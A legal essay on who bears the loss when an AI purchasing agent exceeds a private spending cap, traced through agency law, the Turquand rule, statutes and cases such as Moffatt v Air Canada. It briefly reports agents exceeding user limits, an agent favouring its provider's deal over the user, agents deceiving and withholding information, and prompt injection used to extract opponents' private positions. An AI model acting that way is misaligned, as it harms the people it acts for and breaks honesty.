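# When a counterparty may rely on an AI agent whose spending or action limits are private

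## The parties, the kinds of authority and a dispute over a hidden limit

AI agents are software systems, usually built on large language models, that work on their own through the steps needed to reach a goal a person sets. In commerce, they can choose a product, negotiate the price, place the order and pay. Companies and consumers generally limit what their agents may spend or agree to, but the other party to a deal usually cannot see those limits. When an agent exceeds one, someone has to bear the cost. Agency law, which governs when one person's acts bind another, has dealt with this problem in human agents for well over a century.

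Suppose a company's purchasing agent may spend up to £10,000 an order. The agent orders £18,000 of packaging from a supplier that nobody has told about the cap. The supplier ships the packaging and invoices the company, which refuses to pay.

The supplier will say that the company put the agent to work placing orders, that companies ordinarily buy packaging, and that the company is responsible for a cap the supplier had no way of seeing. It will argue that the company could have told outsiders about the £10,000 cap if it wanted the cap to bind them. The company will say that it never agreed to spend £18,000 and that its agent had no power to commit it to that amount. It may offer to return the packaging. It will probably add that everyone knows software makes mistakes, and that a one-line email from the supplier would have caught this one.

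Neither side has lied. The company had a sensible reason to keep the limit private, since a supplier who knows that a buyer can spend up to £10,000 has little reason to quote £7,000.

### Who is who

The principal is the person or company the agent acts for, and may have to honour what the agent agrees to. The deployer puts the AI agent to work and sets its limits. In the packaging dispute, the buying company is both. The user is whoever gives the agent its task, perhaps a warehouse manager requesting more boxes. When a consumer sends an agent shopping, one person is user, deployer and principal. The agent provider builds or runs the agent. The supplier is the counterparty, which lawyers also call the third party or, in company law, the outsider.

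The term "agent provider" often covers several firms. Cheong, Hua and colleagues, in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, distinguish the firm that trains the model, the firm that hosts it and the developer who adds tools and instructions. They argue that having several firms involved breaks the two-party structure that agency law assumes. These firms can have their own interests. Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, imagine a user who wants an item for under $500. The agent finds it at $450 and at $425, and buys at $450 because the firm behind the agent has a deal with that seller. The packaging supplier has no dealings with any of these firms and may not know their names; it knows only that an order came from the company.

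### What the agents buy and agree to

Disputes over hidden limits come up in two common settings, and Riedl and Desai give a real example of each. In the first, a seller's agent deals with customers. A chatbot that an airline had offered to the public authorised a lower fare for a passenger than the airline's pricing policy allowed, and that policy was the hidden limit. In the second, a buyer's agent deals with merchants. A shopping bot bought a dozen eggs for $31.43 after taxes and fees. A merchant in that position may see only the order, with no sign of whether a person or a program placed it.

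Agents have the most room to act in business purchasing. In November 2026 Amazon updated AWS Marketplace, its online store for business software, so that companies can give agents a budget for certain products and decide which purchases need a person's approval. Matt Yanchyshyn, the executive in charge, gave the example of an agent that is building a website, picks an outside sign-in service, and perhaps pays for a month of it (Shao, *AWS Marketplace lets AI agents buy software autonomously*, 2026). He said the buyer is responsible for setting the guardrails. Agents also negotiate. *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone run AI negotiators that close more binding deals with suppliers than any human team could handle.

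Companies are letting agents settle larger sums. Vladimir Keil, who runs the purchasing-agent company Lio, described the usual progression in an October 2026 interview, which 鲍 reported in Chinese in *a16z对话：企业级软件都将被AI Agent重做一遍*. Customers begin with negotiations of $10,000 or $20,000 in which a person approves every round. As they come to trust the agent, they raise the amount it may settle alone from thousands of dollars to tens and even hundreds of thousands. Keil is describing his own company's product, but if he is roughly right, companies are now handing over purchases the size of an £18,000 packaging order. An executive at the compliance firm Vanta told Shao that deals of seven figures and up will always have a human in the loop.

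Consumers have been slower. Wahba (2026) reported in *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* that 54% of adults had used AI for at least one shopping task, but only 23% trusted it to handle transactions for them. Landymore (2026) reported in *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* that the payment processor Stripe recorded about $20 million in orders from AI agents between Black Friday and Cyber Monday 2026, roughly 0.05% of the $40 billion in total payments it handled over the same days a year earlier. Stripe's head of economic research pointed out that the technology was three months old.

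### Actual authority

Whether the £18,000 order binds the company depends first on what authority the agent had. (Strictly, on the traditional view, it had none: a computer program cannot be an agent in law at all, as Kleinberger (2011) puts it. Scholars borrow the agency rules for software anyway, and those rules are easiest to learn with a human agent in mind.)

Actual authority is what the principal has allowed the agent to do. An agent has it when the agent reasonably believes, from what the principal has conveyed to it, that the principal wants it to act as it does. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) gives this standard American definition in a summary of the common law that US courts treat as authoritative.

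Such authority can be express, as when a company's board votes to let its president buy a particular office building (Rasmusen, 2004). It can also be implied. Someone hired to drive a package across the country may buy petrol on the principal's account without asking, because the trip requires it (Open Casebook, *Agency*, 2025).

Implied authority fills gaps in the principal's instructions but does not override a stated limit. Riedl and Desai give the example of an agent who has $100 to get a document delivered by 10 a.m. the next day. Choosing a $95 courier over the $75 postal service is probably within the agent's authority, given the postal service's recent record, but spending $150 would exceed it. On actual authority, then, the company has the stronger case in the packaging dispute, at least if its agent had received the £10,000 cap.

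### Apparent authority

The supplier's case rests on apparent authority. The American Law Institute defines this as the power of an agent, or of someone who only appears to be one, to change the principal's legal position towards others. It exists when the counterparty "reasonably believes the actor has authority" and that belief is "traceable to the principal's manifestations". A manifestation is anything the principal says or does that conveys its wishes, including giving someone a job. The supplier must therefore have reasonably believed that the agent could place the order, and its grounds for that belief must have come from the company.

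*Authority is the eye of the beholder* (Whatley, 2024) quotes an example from the English judge Lord Denning that closely resembles the packaging dispute. In *Hely-Hutchinson v Brayhead* (1968), he described a board that appoints a managing director and tells him not to order goods worth more than £500 without its approval. The director's actual authority stops at £500, but his apparent authority is still the usual authority of a managing director, and it binds the company in dealings with "those who do not know of the limitation".

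The managing director example depends on what authority is "usual" for the role, so it may not help a supplier that dealt with software. People in business have a fair idea of what managing directors may do, but nobody has a settled idea of what purchasing software may do. Even a human job title may not imply a usual authority. Singapore Law Watch's *Law of Agency* describes a 2011 case in which several banks had lent money relying on a finance director's apparent authority, and Singapore's Court of Appeal held that the title "finance director" carried no particular authority to borrow.

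An agent also cannot establish its own authority just by claiming to have it. The English High Court applied that rule in 2024, in a dispute over 80 million face masks that Whatley summarises. The buyer, Uniserve, relied on an email from a Mr Waller about how many masks the manufacturer, Hitex, could produce. The email did not bind Hitex, because Hitex had neither directed nor endorsed him. Uniserve's own intermediary did bind Uniserve, because Uniserve had told it to manage the negotiations. So if the purchasing agent told the supplier that it could spend £50,000, that assurance alone would not bind the company. The supplier would need to rely on something the company itself had done, such as opening a trade account and connecting the agent to it.

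A buyer's agent may well place an order without naming the company it is buying for. Under the American Law Institute's rules, this hidden principal still may not rely on private instructions that leave the agent with less authority than a third party would reasonably have assumed if it had known who the principal was.

The case for apparent authority is practical. Without it, Singapore Law Watch explains, a careful counterparty would have to check every deal with the principal, and principals would have less reason to control their agents. Similarly, the Turquand rule in company law lets outsiders dealing in good faith assume that a company followed its internal procedures.

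### Ratification

If the price of packaging jumps the week after the order, the company may then want the deal. It can't rely on apparent authority, because that doctrine protects the counterparty and the company always knew about its own cap. It has to ratify the order instead. The American Law Institute defines ratification as "the affirmance of a prior act done by another", which then takes effect as if the agent had acted with actual authority. DeMott's *Ratification* notes that the principal can do this unilaterally.

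Under the Restatement, a principal ratifies an order if its conduct justifies a reasonable assumption that it consents. A company that unpacks the boxes and starts using them may therefore have ratified the order, even while its lawyers are still disputing it. It can only ratify the whole order, so it cannot ratify £10,000 of packaging and send back the rest.

A principal could abuse ratification by waiting to see how the market moves before deciding whether to ratify. Singapore Law Watch explains that the principal must therefore ratify within a reasonable time, which is short for perishable goods, and that a counterparty who learns the agent lacked authority can set a reasonable deadline.

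### The agent's own promise, and why software makes it worthless

If the agent had neither kind of authority and the company does not ratify the deal, the supplier has no contract with the company. If the agent were human, the supplier could still sue the agent. Anyone who makes a contract on another's behalf implicitly promises the counterparty that they have the power to do so, a rule that goes back to the English case of *Collen v Wright* in 1857. As Ham explains in *Breach of Warranty of Authority*, liability for breaking this promise, called the warranty of authority, is strict, so an honest mistake is no defence. Damages can cover the profit the counterparty expected and even the cost of an unsuccessful lawsuit against the principal.

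The warranty matters only when the agent lacks apparent authority. If apparent authority binds the company, the supplier loses nothing from the agent's lack of actual authority and could recover at most nominal damages.

The warranty also protects less careful counterparties than apparent authority does. On Ham's reading of the Restatement, the counterparty loses the warranty only if it actually knew that the agent lacked authority. So a supplier that should have asked more questions, and whose belief in the agent's authority was therefore not quite reasonable, would lose against the company but could still recover from a human purchasing officer.

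It would recover nothing by suing the software, even if a court were willing to enter judgment against a program. Cheong and colleagues point out that AI agents have no assets, reputation or freedom to lose.

The company also loses a remedy when its agent is software. When apparent authority binds a principal to a deal it had forbidden, the principal can recover its loss from the agent who disobeyed. In Riedl and Desai's courier example, the agent who spent $150 owes the extra $50. A human purchasing officer might not be able to pay £8,000, but would risk losing their job. With a software agent, the loss stays with the company or the supplier unless one of them can pass it to the agent provider, so the argument over apparent authority matters much more.

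### Three things people call a limit

"The agent may spend up to £10,000" can describe three quite different arrangements.

The limit may be an instruction in the prompt that tells the model what to do. That instruction is one of many inputs that affect the model's output, and nothing stops an order that exceeds the limit. Cheong and colleagues collect evidence that models miss such constraints more often as the constraints multiply and conversations get longer, and that negotiating agents routinely depart from the limits their users set. A prompt may not keep the limit private either. PYMNTS describes a competition of more than 180,000 negotiations between AI agents in which one successful entrant used prompt injection, text crafted so that a model treats it as an instruction, to make opposing agents reveal their private positions. A supplier that learned of the limit this way could hardly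 claim not to have known of it.

The limit may be an enforced cap, which software or a payment system applies outside the model, so that a transaction above it fails whatever the model does. Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?* relays a simple version as advice to consumers, which is to use a separate bank account with a limited balance. An enforced cap only blocks transactions that go through the system applying it. A £10,000 ceiling on the company's payment card would not have stopped the packaging order, because the supplier shipped first and invoiced afterwards.

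The limit may also be in a company policy that the agent never sees. For example, the finance manual might require a director's signature for orders above £10,000, but nobody included that rule in the agent's instructions. This is the most awkward case for the company, because actual authority depends on what the principal conveyed to the agent. A human buyer who had never seen the manual and reasonably thought the company wanted £18,000 of packaging would have actual authority to order it. If the same reasoning applies to software, the supplier could win without relying on apparent authority.

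## What the Turquand rule lets outsiders assume about a company

Companies have long had private limits on who can approve what, such as a finance manual that requires a director's signature on large orders. Their trading partners have rarely been able to check whether anyone followed these limits. In *Royal British Bank v Turquand* (1856), English judges decided who bears the risk that a company broke its own internal rules. The resulting rule, also called the indoor management rule, still applies in much of the common law world.

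### The bank and the bond

The Royal British Bank had let a Welsh coal and railway company draw money on an account. As security, the company gave the bank a bond for £2,000, a formal written promise to pay. Two directors signed it under the company's seal. The company later became insolvent, and the bank sued on the bond. Turquand defended the claim as the company's official manager, roughly the equivalent of a liquidator today.

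The company's deed of settlement was a publicly registered founding document, equivalent to modern articles of association. Under it, the directors could borrow on bond only sums that shareholders had authorised by resolution at a general meeting. The company argued in its defence that no resolution had authorised this bond.

The shareholders had passed a resolution, but it named no amount. According to Todd and Gillyon's *Ostensible or Apparent Authority and the Indoor Management Principle*, it let the directors borrow on bond whatever sums they thought expedient, for whatever periods and at whatever rates of interest. Chief Justice Jervis, who gave the appeal court's judgment, was inclined to think the resolution was sufficient, but he did not base the decision on that. In his view, the bank would win even if the resolution was defective.

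He reasoned that people who deal with a company of this kind must read its governing Act of Parliament and its deed of settlement, "but they are not bound to do more". The bank therefore had to know that the directors needed a resolution. But anyone reading the deed would have found "not a prohibition from borrowing, but a permission to do so on certain conditions", so the bank could infer that the shareholders had met the conditions.

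### Constructive notice

The duty to read the deed is an early form of constructive notice, the doctrine that treated anyone dealing with a company as knowing the contents of its registered documents, even if they had never read them. Seely (2018), in *The Protection Afforded to Third Parties When Contracting with Companies*, traces the doctrine to *Ernest v Nicholls*, which the House of Lords decided the year after *Turquand*.

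The doctrine could be harsh, because a supplier might lose a contract over a clause in a document it had never seen. The Turquand rule softened it by limiting what the outsider was presumed to know. If the deed had capped all borrowing at £1,000, the law would have treated the bank as knowing about the cap, and the bank could not have assumed that the directors had power to give a £2,000 bond. The actual deed left the amount to a general meeting. Ordinary resolutions did not go on the public register, so the bank had no way of knowing what the shareholders had resolved, and the law did not treat it as knowing. Special resolutions did go on the register, so if the deed had required one, the bank could have searched for it and the rule would not have protected the bank.

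Constructive notice also worked only in the company's favour. A company could use its registered documents against an outsider who had not read them, but the outsider could not rely on a clause it had not read. In the English case *Rama Corporation v Proved Tin* (1952), Slade J called the doctrine purely negative for this reason. According to *The Rule in British Bank v Turquand in 1989* (Cain, 1989), the company's articles in that case let the board delegate its powers to a committee of as few as one director. The outsider contracted with a single director who had no actual authority, and looked at the articles only afterwards. It therefore could not argue that the articles had led it to believe the board had delegated its powers.

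Many legislatures have since abolished most of constructive notice, but the Turquand rule has outlived it.

### From missing approvals to missing directors

The House of Lords confirmed and extended the rule in *Mahony v East Holyford Mining Co* (1875). The mining company's articles required two directors and the secretary to sign its cheques. Its bank paid cheques that had the right number of signatures, but nobody had properly appointed the directors who signed them. The company's liquidator tried to make the bank bear the loss. The Lords held that the bank could assume the appointments were in order, since the men running the company were acting as its articles required. After this case, an outsider could presume both that shareholders had approved a loan and that a director's appointment was valid.

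In *Morris v Kanssen* (1946), Lord Simonds approved the wording that courts still use, as in the Privy Council's *East Asia Company Ltd v PT Satria Tirtatama Energindo* (2019): outsiders dealing in good faith "are not bound to inquire whether acts of internal management have been regular". He said the rule was meant to let business run smoothly, but that it protected people who were entitled to assume that all was well "just because they cannot know". It did not protect Morris, who claimed shares that an invalid board had issued to him while he was acting as a director, because a director is supposed to know whether the board is following the company's rules.

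### When an outsider cannot use the rule

Insiders are therefore the clearest exception. Cain's example is *Howard v Patent Ivory Manufacturing Co* (1888), in which directors lent money to their company in return for debentures, a form of secured debt. The directors knew that the shareholders had not passed the necessary resolution, so the debentures did not bind the company. An outsider who knows about the irregularity is in the same position.

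An outsider can lose the rule's protection without knowing for certain that anything is wrong, if the circumstances are suspicious. According to Cain, something about the transaction has to indicate that all is not what it seems. Lawyers say that such facts put a person "on inquiry", meaning that a reasonable person would have asked before going ahead. In *A L Underwood v Bank of Liverpool* (1924), a director paid cheques made out to his company into his own bank account, and the bank asked no questions. In an Australian case from 1985, a finance company accepted a lease although its officer knew that one of the other side's directors had not approved it and that the director's solicitor was questioning its validity. The bank and the finance company both lost.

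It is harder to say whether the rule covers forged documents. The usual argument for an exception is that a forged document is not the company's act at all, so there is no irregular act for the rule to cure. The leading case, *Northside Developments*, shows how easily a question about forgery becomes one about whether the outsider should have been suspicious. In 1979 a director of an Australian company and his son put the company's seal on a mortgage without the other directors' authority. The son signed as company secretary, though he did not hold that office. The mortgage benefited an associated company that the director also managed.

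The New South Wales Court of Appeal held that the mortgage bound the company, and Cain wrote while an appeal was pending. The High Court of Australia reversed the decision in 1990 because the lender should have wondered why a company was mortgaging its land for someone else's debts. The case is therefore better authority on suspicious transactions than on forged signatures. Cain doubted whether a separate forgery exception existed, and noted that the Court of Appeal would not have applied one to a real officer's genuine but unauthorised signature.

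### Why the rule does not create authority

The Turquand rule and apparent authority both protect outsiders against things they could not see, and judges have often confused them. Apparent authority depends on whether the company held this person out as able to make this kind of contract. The Turquand rule covers what happened inside the company, such as whether enough directors attended the meeting.

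*Freeman & Lockyer v Buckhurst Park Properties* (1964) is the standard authority on holding out. One director of a property company acted as its managing director, although the board had never appointed him to the post. The other directors knew and let him carry on. He hired a firm of architects, and the company had to pay their fees. Lord Justice Diplock listed what an outsider in the architects' position must show:

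- Someone represented to the outsider that the agent had authority to make this kind of contract for the company.
- Whoever made that representation had actual authority to manage the company's business, either generally or in the area the contract concerned.
- The outsider relied on the representation when it made the contract.
- The company's constitution did not prevent it from making such a contract or from delegating the power to make it.

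The board let the director act as managing director, and so represented that he had a managing director's usual authority. The architects did not need to have read the company's articles, because they relied on the board's conduct.

If a company has not held someone out as having authority, the Turquand rule does not supply it. In *Houghton v Nothard, Lowe & Wills* (1927), an outsider dealt with one director of a company whose articles allowed the board to delegate its powers. The trial judge thought the outsider could assume that the board had delegated them. Lord Justice Sargant answered that this would leave companies "at the mercy of any servant or agent" who claimed to act for them, since a secretary or junior officer could commit the company to any contract, however strange, because the board might conceivably have given them the power. In the High Court's *Northside* decision, Justice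 Dawson made the same point in words that later judges often quote, saying that the rule "cannot be used to create authority where none otherwise exists".

Malaysia's Federal Court reached the same result in a case that Conventus Law (2018) describes. A contractor dug earth from land belonging to two companies, relying on the word of a man who had left one company's board months earlier. The contractor had not searched the public register, which would have shown that the man had left. The court also held that the Turquand rule does not protect an outsider who has only the agent's own word that the agent has authority.

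Some South African scholars object to tying the rule to agency. Seely reports that F. H. I. Cassim and M. F. Cassim argue that the judges in *Turquand* never mentioned agency or apparent authority, and that the rule is a separate doctrine of company law. The difference could matter in practice, because an outsider relying on apparent authority must show that the company represented something, and a company makes no representation by holding a meeting with too few directors. The objection looks right as history. But even the Cassims accept that an outsider cannot use the rule to assume that the company has authorised a particular person. So on either view, the packaging supplier cannot use the rule to assume that the company authorised this agent to spend £18,000 just because it could have.

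### How much an outsider has to ask

The Privy Council, the London court that hears final appeals from Bermuda and some other places, dealt with both holding out and inquiry in the *East Asia* case. East Asia Company Ltd's only asset was its shares in a company with the right to develop a geothermal site in Bali. Edwin Joenoes, one of its three directors, signed an agreement to sell those shares to an Indonesian developer, PT Satria, for $2 million, which was not due until the power plant's final unit was ready. Joenoes and another director, Ira Hata, stood to receive about $518,500 that they said they were owed, and the third director knew nothing about the sale.

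PT Satria's careful research into East Asia hurt its case, because it had read the company's bye-laws and knew that only the board could approve the sale. Its director had trusted Joenoes, and accepted at trial that he had never seen a document authorising Joenoes to sell or checked whether one existed. The judges held that East Asia had never represented that Joenoes could sell its only asset, and that PT Satria had relied on Joenoes's word instead of on anything the company did. The Turquand rule could not help PT Satria, because it does not let an outsider assume that a board has delegated its power to one director.

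That was enough to decide the appeal, but the judges also gave their view on how much an outsider must ask. They concluded that an outsider cannot rely on apparent authority "if it failed to make the inquiries that a reasonable person would have made", and applied the same standard to the Turquand rule. PT Satria had plenty of reason to ask, since the seller was giving up its only asset and the two directors behind the sale would profit from it. Joenoes and Hata had also offered to cover any loss personally if they lacked the necessary approvals, when it would have been normal to provide a copy of a board resolution.

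Hong Kong's highest court had taken a more lenient view nine years earlier, in a dispute between a Thai bank and a company called Akai. According to Corporate Law and Governance (2010), Lord Neuberger held that the bank could rely on any apparent authority Akai's chief executive had, unless its belief in that authority was dishonest or irrational. Turning a blind eye or being reckless would count against the bank, but ordinary carelessness would not. Lord Neuberger's main reason was that people in business need certainty, so they should be able to rely on what they are told. He added that someone who makes a false statement cannot usually escape the consequences by arguing that a more careful listener would have noticed it was false.

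The Privy Council's answer on the last point is persuasive. A clear false statement discourages the listener from checking, so it would be unfair to blame them for failing to check. But in most disputes over apparent authority, the company has made no clear statement. The outsider has inferred authority from job titles, past dealings and silence, so it makes sense to ask whether that inference was reasonable.

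Lord Neuberger doubted that the two tests would often give different results, but they did for PT Satria. The Court of Appeal in Bermuda had found that PT Satria would fail the reasonable-inquiry test and pass the Hong Kong one, because it had been careless but honest. An outsider who is reckless can still fail the more lenient Hong Kong test. Norton Rose Fulbright, a law firm, describes a later Hong Kong case in which a customer lent $300,000 to a clothing company through one of its directors, without searching the company register or asking for a board resolution. The court found that the director had no apparent authority, and that relying on it would have been reckless anyway. The lender never recovered the outstanding $100,000 and had to return the $200,000 it had already received, because the director had no authority to make the company pay it.

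Tjio and Ang wrote in *No Magic to the Indoor Management Rule* that the *East Asia* decision would relieve generations of law students by clarifying how the two doctrines fit together. PT Satria's barristers, Todd and Gillyon, were less satisfied. Two of the three directors could hold a valid board meeting and win a vote, so the barristers reasonably ask why PT Satria could not assume that Joenoes and Hata had met and approved the sale. But on the judges' approach, Joenoes would still have needed the company's authority to tell outsiders about any such approval, and the company had given him none.

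Privy Council decisions do not bind English courts, and several English judges had followed the Hong Kong test before 2019. The UK Supreme Court has since favoured inquiry by banks in *Philipp v Barclays* (2023), discussed in Fountain Court Chambers' *Tacking fraud a duty of inquiry or a duty if on inquiry* (2026). A bank with reasonable grounds to think that an agent's payment instruction is an attempt to defraud the customer must check before paying. If it pays without checking, it acts without the customer's authority and cannot charge the customer's account. When the instruction is clear and the agent has apparent authority, the bank need not make inquiries.

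A packaging supplier usually resembles the bank with a clear instruction more than it resembles PT Satria. An £18,000 order from a company that regularly buys boxes gives the supplier little reason to ask questions, so the supplier might win under either test, provided the company had held the agent out as its buyer.

### The statutory versions

Several countries have written protections like these into statute. Todd and Gillyon point out that the Turquand rule now matters less in English law because outsiders can use section 40 of the Companies Act 2006. For anyone dealing with a company in good faith, the section treats the directors' power to bind the company, or to authorise others to do so, as free of any limit in the company's constitution. The outsider does not have to check for such a limit, and the company has to prove any bad faith. Under section 40, the Royal British Bank could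 have won without Chief Justice Jervis's reasoning about the deed.

Section 40 would help the packaging supplier much less. It removes limits in the company's constitution on what directors can authorise, and a £10,000 cap in an agent's settings is not such a limit. It also does not establish that the directors authorised a particular buyer, human or AI. Lindgren, in *The Power of a Constitutional Organ of a Registered Company*, noticed a similar gap in the section's 1972 forerunner, which protected transactions "decided on by the directors" without settling what counted as a decision by them.

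Sections 128 and 129 of Australia's Corporations Act list assumptions that an outsider may make about a company, and the company cannot dispute them in court. An outsider may assume that the company has followed its constitution, that the people listed as directors on the public register hold office, and that anyone the company holds out as its agent has the powers such an agent customarily has. It may rely on these assumptions even if the company's officers or agents committed fraud or forgery. It loses an assumption only if it knew or suspected that the assumption was wrong, so the Act protects careless outsiders more than the Privy Council's test does.

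Cain describes a case about a 1986 loan, decided under an earlier version of these sections. One man, who was both a director and the company's accountant, sealed and signed the loan agreement without the board resolution that the articles required. The lender could assume that the company had followed its articles. For AI agents, the assumption about customary powers is the most useful, if courts can find any custom for software that makes purchases.

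South Africa's Companies Act 2008 states the Turquand rule most directly. Under section 20(7), a person dealing with a company in good faith may presume that it has complied with "all of the formal and procedural requirements" in the Act, its founding document and its rules, unless the person knew of a breach or reasonably ought to have known. Directors, senior officers and shareholders cannot rely on this presumption. Seely notes that the Act keeps the older common law rule alongside the section, and a shareholder might still try to rely on that rule. The presumption is an awkward fit for an AI agent's spending cap too, since a cap limits how much the agent may commit and is not usually a procedure for making company decisions.

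### A missing board resolution and a private cap compared

The two limits are most alike in that the company controls each one and the outsider cannot see it. The bank could not look in the coal company's minute book, just as the packaging supplier cannot look at the agent's settings. Cain describes the policy behind the Turquand rule as a choice about who should bear the risk of unauthorised acts. The company usually bears it, because the mistake was made on its side. That reasoning applies well to a company that sets a £10,000 cap and then lets its software send an order for £18,000.

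The comparison with an AI agent's private limits is weaker when the outsider asks for proof. One of the Bermuda judges in the *East Asia* case remarked that producing a board resolution or minutes would have been neither difficult nor expensive. A company can usually show a lender a resolution without giving much away, but showing a supplier its agent's cap would weaken its bargaining position. The company could confirm a single order without revealing the cap, but if every supplier asked it to confirm every order, there would be little point in having an agent.

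A larger difference is that the bank in *Turquand* could read a registered deed, which gave the directors a power to borrow, subject to a condition. The bank inferred that the company had met the condition. A purchasing agent has no registered deed or other published grant of power, so the supplier has to build its case from the company's conduct, such as paying for earlier orders that the agent placed.

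The supplier's position also depends on the form of the cap. If orders above £10,000 need a manager's approval, the supplier can argue, much as the bank did, that the agent could place the order once a manager approved it and that the supplier had no way of seeing whether one had. If the agent may never spend more than £10,000, no internal step could have made the order valid, so the supplier has nothing to presume. It could still win on apparent authority, but under agency law rather than the Turquand rule.

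Lindgren sharply distinguishes the indoor management rule from agency law's rule about secret restrictions. The agency rule governs dealings between two legal persons, a principal and its agent, while the indoor management rule concerns what happens inside a single legal person. On that view, agency law governs a spending cap on a human buyer. A software agent is harder to classify because it is not a legal person. If a court treated its order as the company's own act, a breached cap would look more like an internal irregularity. The supplier would still have to show something that looked like an act of the company, and an order from an unknown program might not be enough.

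The directors in *Turquand* had put the company's seal on the bond. An AI agent has no seal, but it may have a login to the supplier's ordering system, and the Hong Kong loan case suggests how a court might treat that login. The director there had stamped the loan agreement with company chops, the rubber stamps that Hong Kong businesses use on documents. The court held that a company that lets someone use a chop represents only that they may make the kinds of deal for which a chop is normally enough, and these did not include a large and unusual loan. By the same reasoning, a login that the company gave its agent for ordering packaging is good evidence that the agent may order packaging, perhaps even £18,000 of it, but poor evidence that it may commit the company to a five-year warehouse lease.

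## Deciding whose agent it is and whether its acts can bind anyone

The packaging supplier's case could fail before it reaches the question of what the agent seemed authorised to do, because American law requires agents and principals both to be persons. Seng and Tan (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence and Agents*, quote a comment to section 1.04 of the Restatement, under which an agent must be able to hold legal rights and owe legal duties, so "it is not possible for an inanimate object" to be one. The Turquand rule does not help the supplier either, because it cannot create an agent where the company has none.

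If the objection succeeded, companies could keep the good bargains their software made and disown the bad ones. Desai and Riedl (2026) write in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* that if principals could do this with human agents, third parties could never rely on an agent, so principals would lose most of the benefit of having one. Hardly anyone wants that result for software. Some lawyers avoid it by treating the software as a tool, so that its order is the company's own act, while others apply agency law by analogy.

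### Treating the software as a tool

Seng and Tan argue that the software is a tool. It needs no legal personality, because the company makes the contract and uses the software to do it. In their example, an owner trains a dog to fetch beer from a local shop, on the understanding that the owner will pay later. The owner owes the price of the beer, though the dog is not legally an agent. Courts have long reasoned this way about machines. In *Thornton v Shoe Lane Parking* (1971), an English court found a contract between a driver and a garage although the driver had dealt only with a ticket machine.

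In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), the company argued the opposite. After a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that passengers could buy a ticket and claim the discount within 90 days, but it linked to a page on the same website that said the airline did not give the discount retroactively. Moffatt bought the tickets and applied for the discount, and Air Canada refused.

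Air Canada told British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims online, that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. He called that "a remarkable submission" and rejected it because the chatbot was just part of the airline's website. He ordered Air Canada to pay C$650.88 in damages, which came to C$812.02 with interest and fees.

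*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) cites *Moffatt* on a deployer's responsibility for its automated agent. The case is good authority on that point but much weaker authority on contracts. The tribunal found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation, which means carelessly giving false information to someone who reasonably relies on it and suffers a loss. It did not decide that the chatbot had authority to change the fare rules. Those rules were also on the airline's website, so they were not really private, though the tribunal saw no reason why a passenger should trust one part of the website over another. The packaging supplier needs a contract to claim the price of its goods.

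Some companies stand by their AI agents' mistakes without a tribunal ordering them to. Desai and Riedl mention a founder whose AI customer service tools sometimes quoted the wrong price, and who honoured those quotes.

### Applying agency law by analogy

Samir Chopra and Laurence White made the best-known case for the analogy, in a 2009 article and a 2011 book. According to Seng and Tan, they start by arguing that a program that chooses what to buy has discretion, just as a human agent has authority to make decisions that the principal might have made differently. Chopra and White also pointed out that an agent needs very little legal capacity. A child who is too young to be bound by their own contract can still make one that binds a parent, so perhaps software could bind a company without having any rights.

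Seng and Tan answer that even a child must understand enough to consent to the job and carry it out. They also argue that AI systems have no real autonomy, because they act only within parameters that people have set. This second argument has become less convincing. Anthony Bellia wrote in 2001 that bots do what they are programmed to do without exercising judgment, and in 2006 Deborah DeMott compared them to typewriters, calculators and fax machines. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, cites both but says these descriptions are no longer accurate, because today's agents can deceive people and strategically withhold information.

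The objection that a program is not a legal person still applies however capable the software becomes. Companies are legal persons because the law made them so, and the law would have to do the same for a program.

Recent scholars mostly borrow less from agency law than Chopra and White did. Kolt uses it to identify problems, such as vague instructions. A user might tell an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website, without saying which website or what kinds of deal. Agency law has rules for interpreting such instructions, but Kolt doubts that its usual ways of disciplining agents will work on software. Desai and Riedl call AI agents tools, and think that applying agency law directly is not the best way to understand or manage them. They use agency law as a list of harms for engineers to prevent. Neither approach depends on a court finding that software has apparent authority.

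A court could still apply the rule about secret limits by analogy. The reason for the rule applies equally to software, because the company chose what would deal with outsiders on its behalf and only the company knew about the cap.

### Whether a private cap matters if the agent is a tool

If the order is the company's own act, the £10,000 cap matters much less, because courts generally judge an order by what it would convey to a reasonable person receiving it. If a manager privately decides to spend no more than £10,000 and then orders £18,000 of boxes, the company has still bought them. The tool view treats the agent's cap like the manager's private decision, so the supplier need not consider it.

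The company would have to argue mistake instead, saying that it never meant to send the order and that the supplier knew this or could hardly have missed it. Such arguments sometimes succeed. In *Chwee Kin Keong v Digilandmall.com* (2004), a Singapore website listed laser printers at S$66 instead of S$3,854, and six buyers ordered 1,606 of them. The website confirmed the orders automatically. The court held that these exchanges formed contracts but refused to enforce them because the buyers had known that the price was a mistake. An £18,000 packaging order from a regular customer gives the supplier far less reason to suspect a mistake.

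So the supplier usually does better if the law treats the agent as a tool. A supplier that should have asked questions may lose under apparent authority, but a supplier that was merely careless will often keep its contract under the law of mistake.

The choice also affects what the company can do. On the tool view, the company was a party to the contract from the start, so if packaging prices rise after the order, it can insist on delivery without ratifying anything. It also doesn't matter whether anyone gave the agent the company's spending policy, because the contract doesn't depend on the agent's actual authority.

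I would hesitate to follow the tool view all the way, though, and so should a court.

Ticket machines and fax machines rarely go wrong, and when they do, the error is usually obvious. An AI agent can make plausible errors, such as ordering a sensible product in a quantity that is surprising but not absurd. Under the tool view, a supplier that suspects an error but isn't sure has a strong reason not to ask.

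### Whose knowledge counts when both sides use software

When a party tries to escape a contract because of a mistake, the outcome depends on what the other side knew. If that side also uses software, the court has to decide whose knowledge to examine. The leading case is *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), from Singapore's Court of Appeal. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange on which B2C2 traded using its own program. In April 2017 a fault at Quoine cut its system off from outside market prices. The system then began closing out some customers' positions by buying the currency ether at whatever price the exchange still offered. B2C2's program was offering ether at 10 bitcoin each, about 250 times the market rate, because its programmer had set that as a fallback price for when market data ran out. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

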